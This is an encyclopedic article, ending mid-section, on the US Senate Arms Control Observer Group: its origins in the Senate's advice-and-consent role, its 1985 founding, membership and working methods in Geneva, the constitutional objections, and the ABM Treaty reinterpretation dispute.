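# The Senate Arms Control Observer Group and Senate involvement in treaty negotiations

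## The Senate's treaty role and its part in negotiations before 1985

The Senate Arms Control Observer Group was a bipartisan group of United States senators that followed ongoing arms control negotiations from 1985 to 1999, at first those with the Soviet Union. Its members travelled to the talks as observers and could listen and advise the American delegation, but not negotiate. In 1999 the Senate replaced the group with the National Security Working Group, which still exists. Both bodies were a response to an awkward feature of American government, which is that the president's representatives write a treaty, often over several years, and the Senate then votes on the finished text under a rule that lets a minority block it.

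### From signature to ratification

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president makes treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), written for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, is a standard account of this process.

The president chooses the negotiators and instructs them on what to seek, though the Senate must confirm any he appoints as ambassadors. When the parties agree on a text, their representatives sign it. Signature ends the bargaining but, for a treaty of this kind, does not yet bind the United States. In the meantime, a signatory is supposed to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The secretary of state then submits the text to the president, who sends it to the Senate with a message asking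 for approval. The president may delay this step, and in rare cases presidents have never sent a signed treaty to the Senate.

In the Senate the treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which usually holds a hearing, writes a report and recommends approval, but can also take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate when a two-year Congress ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it by then, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again.

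The Senate's final vote on a treaty is on a resolution of ratification, the text by which it gives its consent. Senators can attach conditions to the resolution, each by a simple majority. A reservation changes what the United States is obliged to do, so the other party must accept it. An understanding interprets a provision without changing the obligation, and a declaration records the Senate's opinion on a related matter. Senators may also amend the treaty itself, which sends the president back to the other government with a new text.

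The resolution as a whole needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president has to win votes from the other party. Absences lower the number of votes needed. On 19 March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany after the First World War. With 84 senators voting, approval required 56 votes, so the treaty failed by seven although 58 percent voted for it.

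After the Senate approves a treaty, the president ratifies it by signing an instrument declaring that the United States consents to be bound. He may refuse to sign if he dislikes the Senate's conditions. A treaty between two countries usually enters into force when they exchange these instruments. Senators and journalists often use "ratification" loosely for the whole process, including the Senate's vote.

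The Senate rarely rejects a treaty as plainly as it did the Treaty of Versailles. The Congressional Research Service counted only three treaties that the Senate definitively rejected between 1920 and 2001. Far more often, a treaty without enough support never comes to a vote and stays in committee for years until a president withdraws or replaces it.

### Advice and consent

The Senate gives advice while a treaty's terms are still open and consents by voting at the end. The Constitution does not specify when or how the Senate should give its advice. The framers seem to have expected it before and during negotiations, because in the diplomacy of their day a sovereign was thought to have a duty to ratify whatever his envoy signed, as long as the envoy had followed his instructions. Under that doctrine, a Senate that first saw a treaty after signature would have been too late to influence it,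 so it needed to help shape the instructions.

The Senate soon began to influence treaties by attaching conditions to its consent. It approved a 1797 treaty with Tunis on condition that one article be suspended and renegotiated, and Tunis agreed. Britain refused a Senate amendment to a convention of 1803, which became the first treaty to fail for that reason. The head of the British Foreign Office called the American practice "new, unauthorized and not to be sanctioned", but other governments gradually got used to it. Once senators could attach conditions after a treaty was negotiated, they had less need to be consulted beforehand, and presidents had less reason to consult them. As a result, senators' objections tended to arrive after both governments had signed, when they were hardest to meet.

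### Agreements without a two-thirds vote

Most binding international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, which the president concludes without submitting them to the Senate for two-thirds consent. They bind the country under international law just as treaties do. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) divides them into three kinds by the source of the president's authority. A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute that both houses pass before or after the negotiation. A second kind rests on an earlier treaty. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents also make political commitments that are not legally binding.

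Executive agreements have come to far outnumber treaties. Between 1789 and 1839 the United States concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements; between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. In 1985 it concluded 8 treaties and 336 executive agreements. Many of the executive agreements cover routine business that the Senate would not want to debate.

Arms control is an exception. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 barred the government from committing the country to reduce its armaments except by treaty or further legislation. In practice, presidents have sent most arms control agreements to the Senate as Article II treaties. The notable departure before 1985 was the Interim Agreement of 1972, one of two accords from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon submitted it to both houses, where it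 needed only simple majorities. For a larger or more lasting agreement, a president had to expect to need 67 votes in the Senate.

### Washington's visit and the retreat from advice

George Washington first tried to take the Senate's advice in person. On 8 August 1789 he told a Senate committee that for treaties "oral communications seem indispensably necessary", because they involved so much discussion. On 22 August he went to the Senate chamber with his secretary of war, Henry Knox, and asked the senators seven questions. Their answers were to guide the commissioners negotiating a treaty with the southern Indian nations.

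Washington's visit to the Senate went badly. William Maclay, a senator from Pennsylvania, complained in his journal that he could not follow the reading over the noise of passing carriages. He also thought that nobody could examine the matter fairly with the president sitting there, and he wanted the papers sent to a committee. When a senator proposed this, Washington, by Maclay's account, "started up in a violent fret" and protested that it defeated the purpose of his coming. He returned the following Monday and got votes on the remaining questions. No later president has come to the chamber to ask for advice and consent in this way. The well-known story that Washington swore he would be damned if he went there again is third-hand. John Quincy Adams recorded it in his memoirs after hearing it from William Crawford.

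The Congressional Research Service points out that Washington continued to consult the Senate in writing, sometimes in great detail. In May 1792 he asked whether senators would approve a payment of up to $40,000 to ransom thirteen American captives in Algiers, and if not, what sum they would accept. But he did not always ask. Before one treaty with the Indian nations of the Northwest, his cabinet unanimously advised against consulting the Senate, fearing that the plans would reach the British minister and the American side would lose any chance of getting more than its minimum terms. The same fear of leaks arose almost two centuries later in the nuclear talks.

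By the end of Washington's presidency, the Senate usually learned of a negotiation when it confirmed the envoy, and saw his instructions only when it received the completed treaty. James Polk asked for the Senate's advice on dividing the Oregon Territory before signing the treaty of 1846, but by then this was unusual. Presidents and secretaries of state who wanted the Senate's opinion tended to consult individual senators instead.

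### Senators as delegates, 1814 to 1945

Some presidents went further and put members of Congress on the delegation. James Madison appointed Senator James Bayard and the Speaker of the House, Henry Clay, to the commission that negotiated the Treaty of Ghent with Britain in 1814. Both resigned from Congress first. Article I of the Constitution bars anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress, and lawyers have argued ever since over whether a temporary seat on a delegation counts as an office. The practice also raised a separation-of-powers objection, because a senator on a delegation works under the president's instructions and later has to judge the result as an independent member of the Senate.

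William McKinley accepted those difficulties in September 1898, when he put three senators on the commission that negotiated peace with Spain. Woodrow Wilson believed that a president should not consult the Senate as an equal partner, and he included no senators in the delegation to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. The Senate twice refused its consent to the treaty he brought back. Politicians came to see the absence of senators from the delegation as one cause of that defeat. It is impossible to say how much it contributed, since the treaty also raised substantive disputes, above all over the League of Nations.

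After the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, Wilson's successors included senators in negotiations. Warren Harding sent Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who had led the fight against Versailles, and the Democrat Oscar Underwood to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, which produced four treaties. Herbert Hoover appointed two senators to the London naval conference of 1930.

The fullest use of the method came with the United Nations Charter. Four of the eight American delegates at San Francisco in 1945 were members of Congress, among them Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg. All four signed the Charter. Members of Congress had been involved since May 1942, when Connally and the Republican Warren Austin joined the government's planning committee for the postwar order. By 1944 a bipartisan group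 of eight members was meeting weekly. Connally and Vandenberg played a similar part in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, and Senator Walter George wrote one of its provisions. These are the best cases for early involvement, because senators changed the text. But leaders of both parties wanted the agreements, which makes it hard to tell how much including senators achieved.

### Advisers at the nuclear talks

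After the war, administrations often compromised by bringing members of Congress to negotiations as advisers or observers. These members could hear confidential briefings and give opinions without acting for the president, which avoided much of the constitutional trouble.

Even a three-day visit could allow a senator to give useful advice. In May 1966, Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania visited the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference in Geneva, where he sat in on two plenary sessions and meetings of the American staff and talked privately with the chief Soviet delegate. The conference was deadlocked over a ban on all nuclear tests because Moscow would not allow inspectors on its territory. While the terms could still change, Clark (1966) warned in *Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference* that without such inspections it would be "very difficult indeed" to win the Senate's approval, and cited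 a Senate subcommittee that was firmly against any ban open to cheating.

The Carter administration tried it on a much larger scale in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), which aimed at a lasting limit on long-range nuclear weapons. Senators showed their mood early, when Carter nominated Paul Warnke to lead the delegation. They confirmed him by 58 to 40 on 9 March 1977, according to *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. A nomination needs only a simple majority, but 33 of the 98 senators voting could have blocked a treaty, and 40 had opposed Warnke.

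During 1977 and 1978, 26 senators served in Geneva as official advisers to the negotiating team. The administration briefed other senators at home. Warnke and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, briefed the Foreign Relations Committee in closed session twice in November 1977, and the committee published the transcript, with classified material removed, as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). Vance also appeared at closed hearings chaired by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State and the talks' most formidable critic.

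The consultations had a drawback, because details of the negotiations could become public before the treaty was finished. In October 1977 the *New York Times* printed the outline of a compromise the two governments were still negotiating. Weeks later Paul Nitze, a former senior official who opposed the emerging treaty, released seven pages of detail on the negotiating positions. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT Debate in Transition* (1978) is a diary of those weeks by the federation's director, a lobbyist for arms control, who suspected that critics wanted to wreck the treaty early by getting its details into print. He did not know who had leaked the first story, and nothing in his account ties it to a senator. He also complained that opponents could attack individual provisions as soon as they heard of them, while supporters could hardly defend a treaty that did not yet exist.

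### The three treaties of the 1970s

When new talks on nuclear and space weapons opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, members of the Observer Group, which the Senate had called for in a unanimous resolution that January, were there to explain what they wanted. Their joint statement, in a release from Senator Bob Dole's office, *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (1985), gave as the long-term aim to avoid repeating the 1970s, when three presidents in a row had signed arms control treaties that the Senate never approved. The senators did not list the three, but the description fits these:

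- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear weapon tests to an explosive force of 150 kilotons, and it stalled over doubts that the United States could verify Soviet compliance and over Carter's preference for a complete ban.
- The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which Gerald Ford signed in 1976, put the same 150-kiloton limit on single explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, and it stalled alongside the test ban because the two went to the Senate as a pair.
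- The SALT II Treaty, which Carter signed on 18 June 1979, set equal ceilings on the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and it stalled when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December and Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate.

The Senate never voted down the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty or SALT II, but all three were still pending in 1985. It consented to the first two in 1990, after negotiators had added stronger verification. While the treaties were pending, the United States observed the 150-kiloton limit on its tests, and in 1982 Ronald Reagan said that he would not undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States was therefore keeping to limits that it had never legally accepted and that either side could drop.

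The reasoning of the Observer Group's founders depends most on SALT II, and the reasons for the treaty's failure are in dispute. Some critics held that it was bad for American security. Others believed that it would have passed if the Soviet Union had behaved better abroad. In *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a RAND Corporation paper, Alan Platt (1982) put more weight on the Carter administration's own mistakes, most of which came before the signing. Officials had presented SALT II as a modest step towards a better treaty, which drew attention to its defects and made even senators who favoured arms control less enthusiastic.

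The dates give Platt some support. NBC News and Associated Press polls found that 72 percent of Americans favoured the agreement and 19 percent opposed it in April 1979. By September, three months before the invasion of Afghanistan, 43 percent were in favour and 50 percent against. Nineteen senators had signed a letter setting out serious concerns, which the State Department covers in its documentary history of the talks. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, flew to the Soviet Union that summer to discuss the treaty with Leonid Brezhnev, a trip Brumage describes in *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in November, with 2 reservations and 18 statements and understandings. Public polls are weak evidence of how senators would have voted, and since no vote took place, nobody can say whether the 26 advisers would have been more favourable than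 their colleagues. But the treaty had already lost much of its public support before the invasion, so the invasion alone cannot explain its failure.

Byrd, by then minority leader, was one of the two sponsors of the 1985 resolution. The day after it passed, Byrd argued in a release from Senator Bob Dole's office, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), that senators' informal reactions would help the negotiators most "at a time before final decisions on specific issues are made".

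## 1985: how the Observer Group was set up and how it worked

The Senate passed the resolution on 3 January 1985, the first day of the 99th Congress. Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, introduced it that day with Byrd and called arms control a fitting focus for "the first substantive act of this new Senate". The resolution was prompted by a meeting in Geneva on 7 and 8 January, at which the secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, hoped to settle an agenda for new talks on nuclear weapons.

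Senator Bob Dole's office published the text of the resolution in *Dole and Byrd Introduce Arms Control Resolution* (1985). Most of it encourages the administration. The senators commended Reagan for making arms reduction a priority of his second term, urged him to approach the talks with "creativity and flexibility", and wished Shultz success. Only the fifth and last clause mentions observers. It recommended that the president include a bipartisan group of senators, proposed by the majority and minority leaders, as official observers on the American delegation to "any formal negotiations which take place".

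A resolution of this kind records the Senate's opinion and has no legal force. The senators were asking Reagan for places on his delegation to negotiations that did not yet exist, and he could have refused. Dole's covering release caused confusion by describing the group as observers "to the meeting", and the next day the two leaders made clear that the senators would not join Shultz in Geneva.

That same day, 4 January, Dole and Byrd named ten senators and authorised two of them, the Republican Ted Stevens of Alaska and the Democrat Sam Nunn of Georgia, to work out the details with the administration. Shultz wrote on 5 January to welcome the step, which he thought could improve consultation and help create the unity the country needed. On 8 January he and Gromyko issued a joint statement on the coming negotiations. On 26 January the two governments announced that the talks would open in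 Geneva on 12 March (Reagan Library, 1985).

The Observer Group was thus formed three weeks before the date of the talks was announced and nearly ten weeks before they began. The United States and the Soviet Union had no arms talks under way that January, although the policy analyst Nickolas Roth wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* that they were already negotiating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles when the group formed. Their delegations met in March for the first time in 15 months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. and Soviets Open New Geneva Arms Negotiations*. This timing matters to the founders' case because the observers could follow the negotiation from its first day, whereas the 26 senators who advised on SALT II had joined one that was already more than four years old.

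### The twelve members

The membership changed a little between the announcement and the first trip, as two releases from Senator Bob Dole's office show.

| | 4 January 1985 | 12 March 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Ted Stevens (R), chairman; Sam Nunn (D), co-chairman | Stevens (R), Nunn (D), Richard Lugar (R) and Claiborne Pell (D), all co-chairmen |
| Other Republicans | Barry Goldwater, Lugar, Don Nickles, Malcolm Wallop | Nickles, Wallop, John Warner |
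| Other Democrats | Al Gore, Edward Kennedy, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Pell | Gore, Kennedy, Moynihan |
| Ex officio | Dole (R), Byrd (D) | Dole (R), Byrd (D) |

Goldwater, of Arizona, was on the first list, but Warner, of Virginia, had replaced him by the second. The change came early, as the 1985 index to the Congressional Record has an entry under *Arms Control* for 22 January on a recommendation that Warner become an observer. Dole's office gave no reason for the change. Goldwater had just become chairman of the Armed Services Committee and may have been too busy, but this is a guess. Roth lists the March members as the group's first, which leaves Goldwater out.

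Lugar had just become chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which would hold hearings on any arms control treaty, and Pell was its senior Democrat. They now ran the group with Stevens and Nunn, who was the senior Democrat on Armed Services. The group might have looked like a rival to the committees if their leaders had not helped run it.

Each party had six of the twelve places, counting the two leaders, although the Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats and would have had more places than the Democrats on an ordinary committee. The even split suited a body meant to find out what two-thirds of the Senate would accept. The members also held widely differing views. Kennedy had led the Senate campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze, and Wallop was one of the Senate's earliest advocates of missile defences in space. A treaty that satisfied both men would probably have had little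 trouble winning 67 votes.

The group's membership changed over time. Dan Quayle, a Republican from Indiana, joined on 5 February 1987, according to the Congressional Record index, under *Treaties* (1987).

### The opening of the Geneva talks

Dole and Byrd led the group's first trip, from 9 to 12 March 1985. The party numbered ten because Wallop and Moynihan stayed behind, planning to attend later rounds.

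They arrived as the Soviet leadership was changing. Konstantin Chernenko died on the Sunday before the talks opened, and Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded him. The chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, told reporters that he would not ask for a recess to attend the funeral, and that Gorbachev had already chaired the Politburo meeting that approved the negotiating instructions. The first session went ahead on Tuesday and lasted two and three-quarter hours.

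The delegations disagreed from the start about what to discuss. NZPA's *Moscow team arrives for Geneva parley* reported that Karpov, on his arrival, spoke of nuclear and space arms "in their inter-relationship", a phrase taken almost word for word from the Shultz-Gromyko statement, while the Americans' arrival statement did not mention space weapons. The Soviets wanted limits on space arms first and were likely to hold up everything else until they got them. The Americans wanted each subject to move at its own pace. The dispute stemmed from Reagan's missile defence research programme, which later caused trouble between the administration and the Senate as well.

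After the session, the head of the American delegation, Max Kampelman, read a short statement and refused to take questions, because he and Karpov had agreed to keep the talks confidential. The senators, who had made no such promise, held a press conference in Geneva the same day and issued a joint statement, which Senator Bob Dole's office released in Washington.

Much of the statement repeated the January resolution, but a new paragraph complained of Soviet violations of existing agreements. The senators wrote that if Moscow genuinely wanted a treaty "that can be ratified and entered into force", it would have to be far more forthcoming about these violations. Stevens told the press that the most useful thing the Soviet Union could do for the talks was to dismantle a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The station appeared to break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972,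 which limited defences against long-range missiles. It was the most serious of as many as 14 violations that the administration alleged.

Karpov replied that somebody was "making a fuss about nothing" and that such questions belonged in the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body for complaints about compliance. The senators had conceded in their statement that the commission was normally the right place, but they raised the matter because they wanted the Soviet government to know what the Senate would hold against a new treaty. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the visiting senators seemed unanimous in backing the administration on this point.

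The episode shows a use for the observers that the January resolution had not mentioned. When American negotiators said that the Senate would never accept a provision, the other side could always suspect a bargaining trick. The warning was harder to dismiss when Kennedy and Nickles had both put their names to it. It may still have had little effect, since Karpov brushed it aside within hours and the senators were repeating a charge that the administration had already made.

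### House observers

*Time* reported that the House of Representatives also sent a bipartisan group to the opening. Going by the *Congressional Record* index, the Democratic majority had chosen its observers by 30 January and the Republicans dealt with theirs on 7 February. The House does not vote on treaties, so its members were not there to prepare for a vote.

On 18 March, six days after the Geneva talks opened, the Senate debated whether to release money for the MX, a large new land-based missile, and the House took up the same question a week later. Members put editorials in the *Congressional Record* on whether the missile would help the Americans in Geneva, including one titled "MX Is Not a Useful Bargaining Chip", and the House record for 26 March includes a statement on the missile by Kampelman. Representatives who voted on the MX were deciding part of what the American delegation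 had to bargain with, whether or not they ever saw the resulting treaty.

### How the observers worked

The senators took turns going to Geneva, on a schedule that the chairman and co-chairman drew up. No senator could have stayed there indefinitely, as *Time* had expected a Senate representative to do. Two weeks into the talks, Keller (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *At Arms Talks* that most members of the delegation would alternate between two months in Geneva and two in Washington, possibly for years.

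The U.S. delegation that senators visited worked on rented floors above a lamp shop, where about 90 people shared offices meant for half that number. Seven had the rank of ambassador, and the rest included treaty lawyers, interpreters, archivists and people who wrote the cables to Washington. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the civilian side of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency each had their own representatives, with their own views of what the United States should seek.

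The observers also had three sets of talks to follow. Kampelman led the whole American delegation as well as its negotiations on space and defensive arms. John Tower handled long-range nuclear weapons, and Maynard Glitman handled intermediate-range ones. The lines of authority were loose, and Tower had told a Senate hearing that he reported directly to the president. The Soviet side insisted that the three subjects be settled together, so a senator who followed only one of them would have missed most of the possible trades.

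In Geneva, the observers dealt mainly with the American negotiators. Senators could share their own views with the negotiators, question them and talk candidly in confidence, according to Roth's history for the Federation of American Scientists, which draws on the report the group wrote after its first trip. The group hoped that this "interplay of ideas" would help the negotiators as well as the senators.

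It is less clear whether observers sat in on the bargaining between the two sides. On 4 January Byrd had looked forward to regular "access to the negotiating sessions", but Roth describes only meetings with American negotiators and informal ones with Soviet delegates. Attending the formal sessions might have taught a senator less than expected. In Keller's account, the senior diplomat on each side slowly read out a prepared statement at the full session while an interpreter translated. The delegations then broke up into groups of two to six, in which each agency's people met their counterparts and asked, for instance, why that day's statement on mobile missiles seemed to contradict one from two weeks earlier. Much of the bargaining happened in these groups, mostly in English, so a senator who wanted to know how the talks were going needed to hear from the Americans who had taken part in them.

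**Meetings with the Soviet side.** Observers could also meet Soviet delegates on what the group called an "informal" basis, separate from the negotiation. A senator could explain what his colleagues would object to, but he had no authority to make or accept an offer. Later in 1985, several of the same senators, including Nunn and Warner, took that message to Moscow on a separate visit led by Byrd. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Ties 'Very Bad,' Senators Told* reported that Byrd wanted to impress on Gorbachev that a treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Georgy Arbatov, the best-known Soviet specialist on America, was unmoved, saying that the problem was to get treaties in the first place and that "there is nothing to ratify".

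Between visits to Geneva, the group held regular closed briefings in Washington for senators and their staff. The talks paused for about half the year, when the American negotiators were back in Washington, which must have made this easier. Some staff members could also read classified papers. This access probably helped the group as much as the trips did, because a senator might spend three or four days a year in Geneva, while an aide with the right clearance could follow the positions week by week and tell him when something had changed. Members and their aides studied earlier arms control treaties, Soviet compliance, and missile defence and its connection with offensive weapons.

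**Reports to the Senate.** The observers had a formal duty to "monitor and report to the Senate" on the progress of the negotiations. They first reported in speeches. The *Congressional Record* index lists floor discussion of the group's role on 7, 14 and 20 March and 1 May. A written report on the opening of the talks took up 14 pages of the *Record* on 13 June. Because it was public, it could not include the details that Kampelman and Karpov had agreed to keep confidential. The other 88 senators depended on closed briefings or conversations with colleagues who had been at the talks for those details.

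"The Senators will not function as negotiators," Dole's office stated in March. Observers could not speak for the United States, present proposals or veto the president's instructions to his delegation. They also could not promise anything on the Senate's behalf, since each of the twelve had only one vote. Even their ability to advise depended partly on the administration. Under the March statement, they would respond when officials asked for advice and stood ready to offer counsel when major changes in the American position were under consideration. An administration that did not ask, or did not mention a change until it had made it, could leave them with little to advise on.

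### What the founders wanted from it

The founders' first complaint was that most senators learned about a treaty too late. Byrd argued that the Foreign Relations Committee's members became experts while the rest of the Senate began to understand the issues only after the negotiation was over. In its 1985 report, the group described the Senate's attention to arms control as sporadic and blamed this for the unsatisfactory results of recent years, meaning the three unapproved treaties of the 1970s. Members wanted to be "completely conversant" with arms control before they had to vote.

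This was a fair criticism of the committee system, though it does not fit SALT II very well, because that treaty had many Senate advisers and well-informed critics. The founders could claim that their own arrangement was more regular, since it had a fixed membership with leaders from both parties and a duty to report back, whereas the SALT II advisers had served individually.

Nunn also wanted the Senate to carry out "both halves" of its constitutional responsibility, giving advice as well as consent. In the past it had mainly been concerned with consent. This was a modest version of what Washington had tried in 1789. Twelve senators would give their opinions informally and in private, and the whole Senate would not be asked to vote on a negotiating position. The advice was the observers' own, so it would not help the negotiators if the observers misjudged their colleagues.

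They also hoped to rebuild agreement between the parties. Lugar thought the group "tremendously important to forming a consensus on which ratification might occur". Shultz expected its contributions to help the administration find positions with wide support in Congress and among the public. The group's report endorsed the administration's efforts. If the talks broke down, members expected to help other senators explain the reasons to the American public.

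According to Roth, the group's main purpose was to support Reagan's arms control policy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy organisation, likewise credits it with helping the administration to build support for the negotiations. Both are sympathetic accounts from organisations that favour arms control, and they rely heavily on what the founders said. But the documents of 1985 support their account of the intentions behind the group. The resolution opened with praise for the president, and Shultz welcomed the group within two days. The administration had good reason to welcome it, since it gave up no control over the talks and gained early notice of objections that might otherwise have surfaced after a treaty was signed.

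Roth attributes two passages to the founding resolution that are not in the text of 3 January, one on the senators' "obligation to become as knowledgeable as possible" and another about restoring a bipartisan spirit. Both probably come from a later resolution, S. Res. 86, which the *Congressional Record* index also connects with the observers. In December 1985 the Senate had before it a third resolution, S. Res. 283, on the group that the first two had designated. The January text did little more than give the group its place on the delegation, and the senators worked out its purposes over the following months.

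### The constitutional objection

Nunn's reading of the advice power conflicts with an equally old view that the Senate has no place in the negotiation itself. The strongest statement of that view is the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). The Court wrote that the president makes treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, "but he alone negotiates", and that the Senate cannot intrude. The passage is weaker as a precedent than it sounds, because the case was about an embargo on arms sales to two countries at war in South America, and the justices did not have to decide who may sit on an American delegation. Lawyers for the executive branch still rely on it.

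They did so in 1990, in a dispute that shows how close the Observer Group came to the constitutional limit. Congress had passed a bill that withheld money from any American delegation to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a standing forum of Western and Soviet-bloc states, unless the delegation included representatives of a particular commission. Members of Congress held 18 of the commission's 21 seats. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, found the condition plainly unconstitutional on two grounds in *Issues Raised by Foreign Relations Authorization Bill* (1990).

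One ground was that the president alone represents the country abroad and must therefore be free to choose his representatives. Congress could not get around this by making the requirement a condition of funding. The other ground was secrecy. A representative of Congress on the delegation would have "regular and unsupervised access to privileged information", and the president would lose control over what Congress learned about a negotiation and when. The lawyers quoted John Jay, who had defended the treaty clause in *The Federalist* partly because it let the president keep secrets that foreign informants would not trust to the Senate.

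President George H. W. Bush signed the bill into law, but in his signing statement, held at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he said he would read the condition as nonbinding, expressing only "the sense of the Congress." The Senate had also taken a nonbinding approach in 1985, when Dole and Byrd only recommended observers and the executive agreed to have them. The Office of Legal Counsel would have had little to object to in that arrangement on the question of who chooses the delegation.

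The opinion is the executive branch's account of its own powers, not a court ruling, and Congress has not always accepted it. The Congressional Research Service's study for the Senate cites a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that requires the president to select members of Congress from particular committees as accredited advisers to American delegations at trade talks. Trade may be a special case, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress had no such clear constitutional basis for requiring a role in nuclear weapons talks, so requesting one was much safer.

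The 1985 delegation also avoided the old dispute over whether Article I lets a sitting member of Congress serve as a delegate. Tower, a senator from Texas until that January, could negotiate because he had left the Senate and the president had appointed him. Stevens and Nunn were still senators, so they came to observe and advise. They held no commission and acted under no one's instructions.

Observer status did less to address the worry about secrecy. A senator who received candid briefings in Geneva knew much of what the Office of Legal Counsel wanted the president to control. The difference was that the administration had chosen to grant this access and could withdraw it. Doing so would have been awkward, because shutting out senators whose votes it needed would have defeated the purpose of inviting them. The administration therefore had to rely mainly on the senators' discretion, as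 the Carter administration had.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had raised another objection in 1816. It reported that Senate interference in a negotiation would weaken the president's responsibility for the outcome, and that this responsibility was the country's best protection. Observers could also make it less clear who was responsible. Senators who had recommended a position and seen the president adopt it would find it harder to vote against the treaty, which was one reason for an administration to want them there. They could still vote against it, and nothing they said in Geneva committed other senators.

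## 1985 to 1988: the ABM Treaty dispute and the INF Treaty

The arrangement could work only if observers trusted the administration, which supplied most of what they knew about the talks. In October 1985, seven months after the talks opened, the administration strained that trust by announcing that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 permitted much more than the Senate had understood when approving it. The dispute lasted almost three years and became part of the Senate's review of the first agreement to come out of Geneva, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

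### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed each side a single defended site with no more than 100 interceptor missiles. Article V also barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was already dividing the delegations in Geneva. It included work on lasers and particle beams that might operate in orbit. Neither side had such weapons when the treaty was signed in 1972, and the dispute was over whether Article V covered them.

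On the traditional or "narrow" reading, the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to study a space-based laser for shooting down missiles in a laboratory but not to test one in orbit. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The narrow reading took that list to describe only the components in use at the time, so a space-based laser also counted as an ABM system.

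The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, proposed a "broad" reading of the treaty. He thought Article II was ambiguous and read its three items as a complete list, so that Article V banned only mobile versions of 1972 technology. He relied on Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty about systems "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future". In it, the two countries agreed not to deploy such systems at their permitted sites without first discussing them and amending the treaty. Sofaer argued that the statement would be redundant if the treaty already covered every future technology, and that since it anticipated new systems, the two countries must have been free to develop and test them. On his reading, the United States could test a laser weapon in space but not deploy it.

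Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Statement D dealt with the fixed, land-based sites, where the treaty let each side develop and test new technology, so it did not loosen Article V. They explained the redundancy by saying that the negotiators had settled the statement before the final wording on those sites. The statement also called future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the same terms that Article V uses. This was the stronger reading of the text. A ban that either side could escape by inventing a new kind of interceptor would have given little protection against a sudden nationwide defence.

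The Heritage Foundation, which supported SDI, argued in *Weighing the Evidence* that the broad reading was legally correct and would allow a faster and cheaper investigation of the new technologies.

Sofaer completed his study in two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty, Paul Nitze, by then a senior Reagan official. After officials met on 4 October to discuss the study, Nitze advised them not to commit themselves publicly before consulting Congress and the allies. Two days later the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the new reading on a Sunday television programme. The observers had offered their counsel on major changes in the American position but had no chance to give it on this one.

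The treaty's other senior American negotiators and the Soviet government rejected the new reading. Within days Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said that SDI tests would keep to the narrow one for the time being.

### The Senate's demand for the record

Sofaer's case rested heavily on the negotiating record. He argued that Soviet negotiators had refused American proposals to limit future technology, and that the final wording was vague enough to leave it unrestricted. Senators could not check this, because the record was secret and they had not seen it in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate does not usually see a treaty's full negotiating record and relies on what officials tell it the treaty means.

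When senators asked for the record, the administration refused. Sofaer cited George Washington's refusal to give Congress the papers on the Jay Treaty, the 1794 agreement with Britain. This was a poor precedent because Washington had withheld those papers only from the House and given them to the Senate, as Sofaer had written in his own book.

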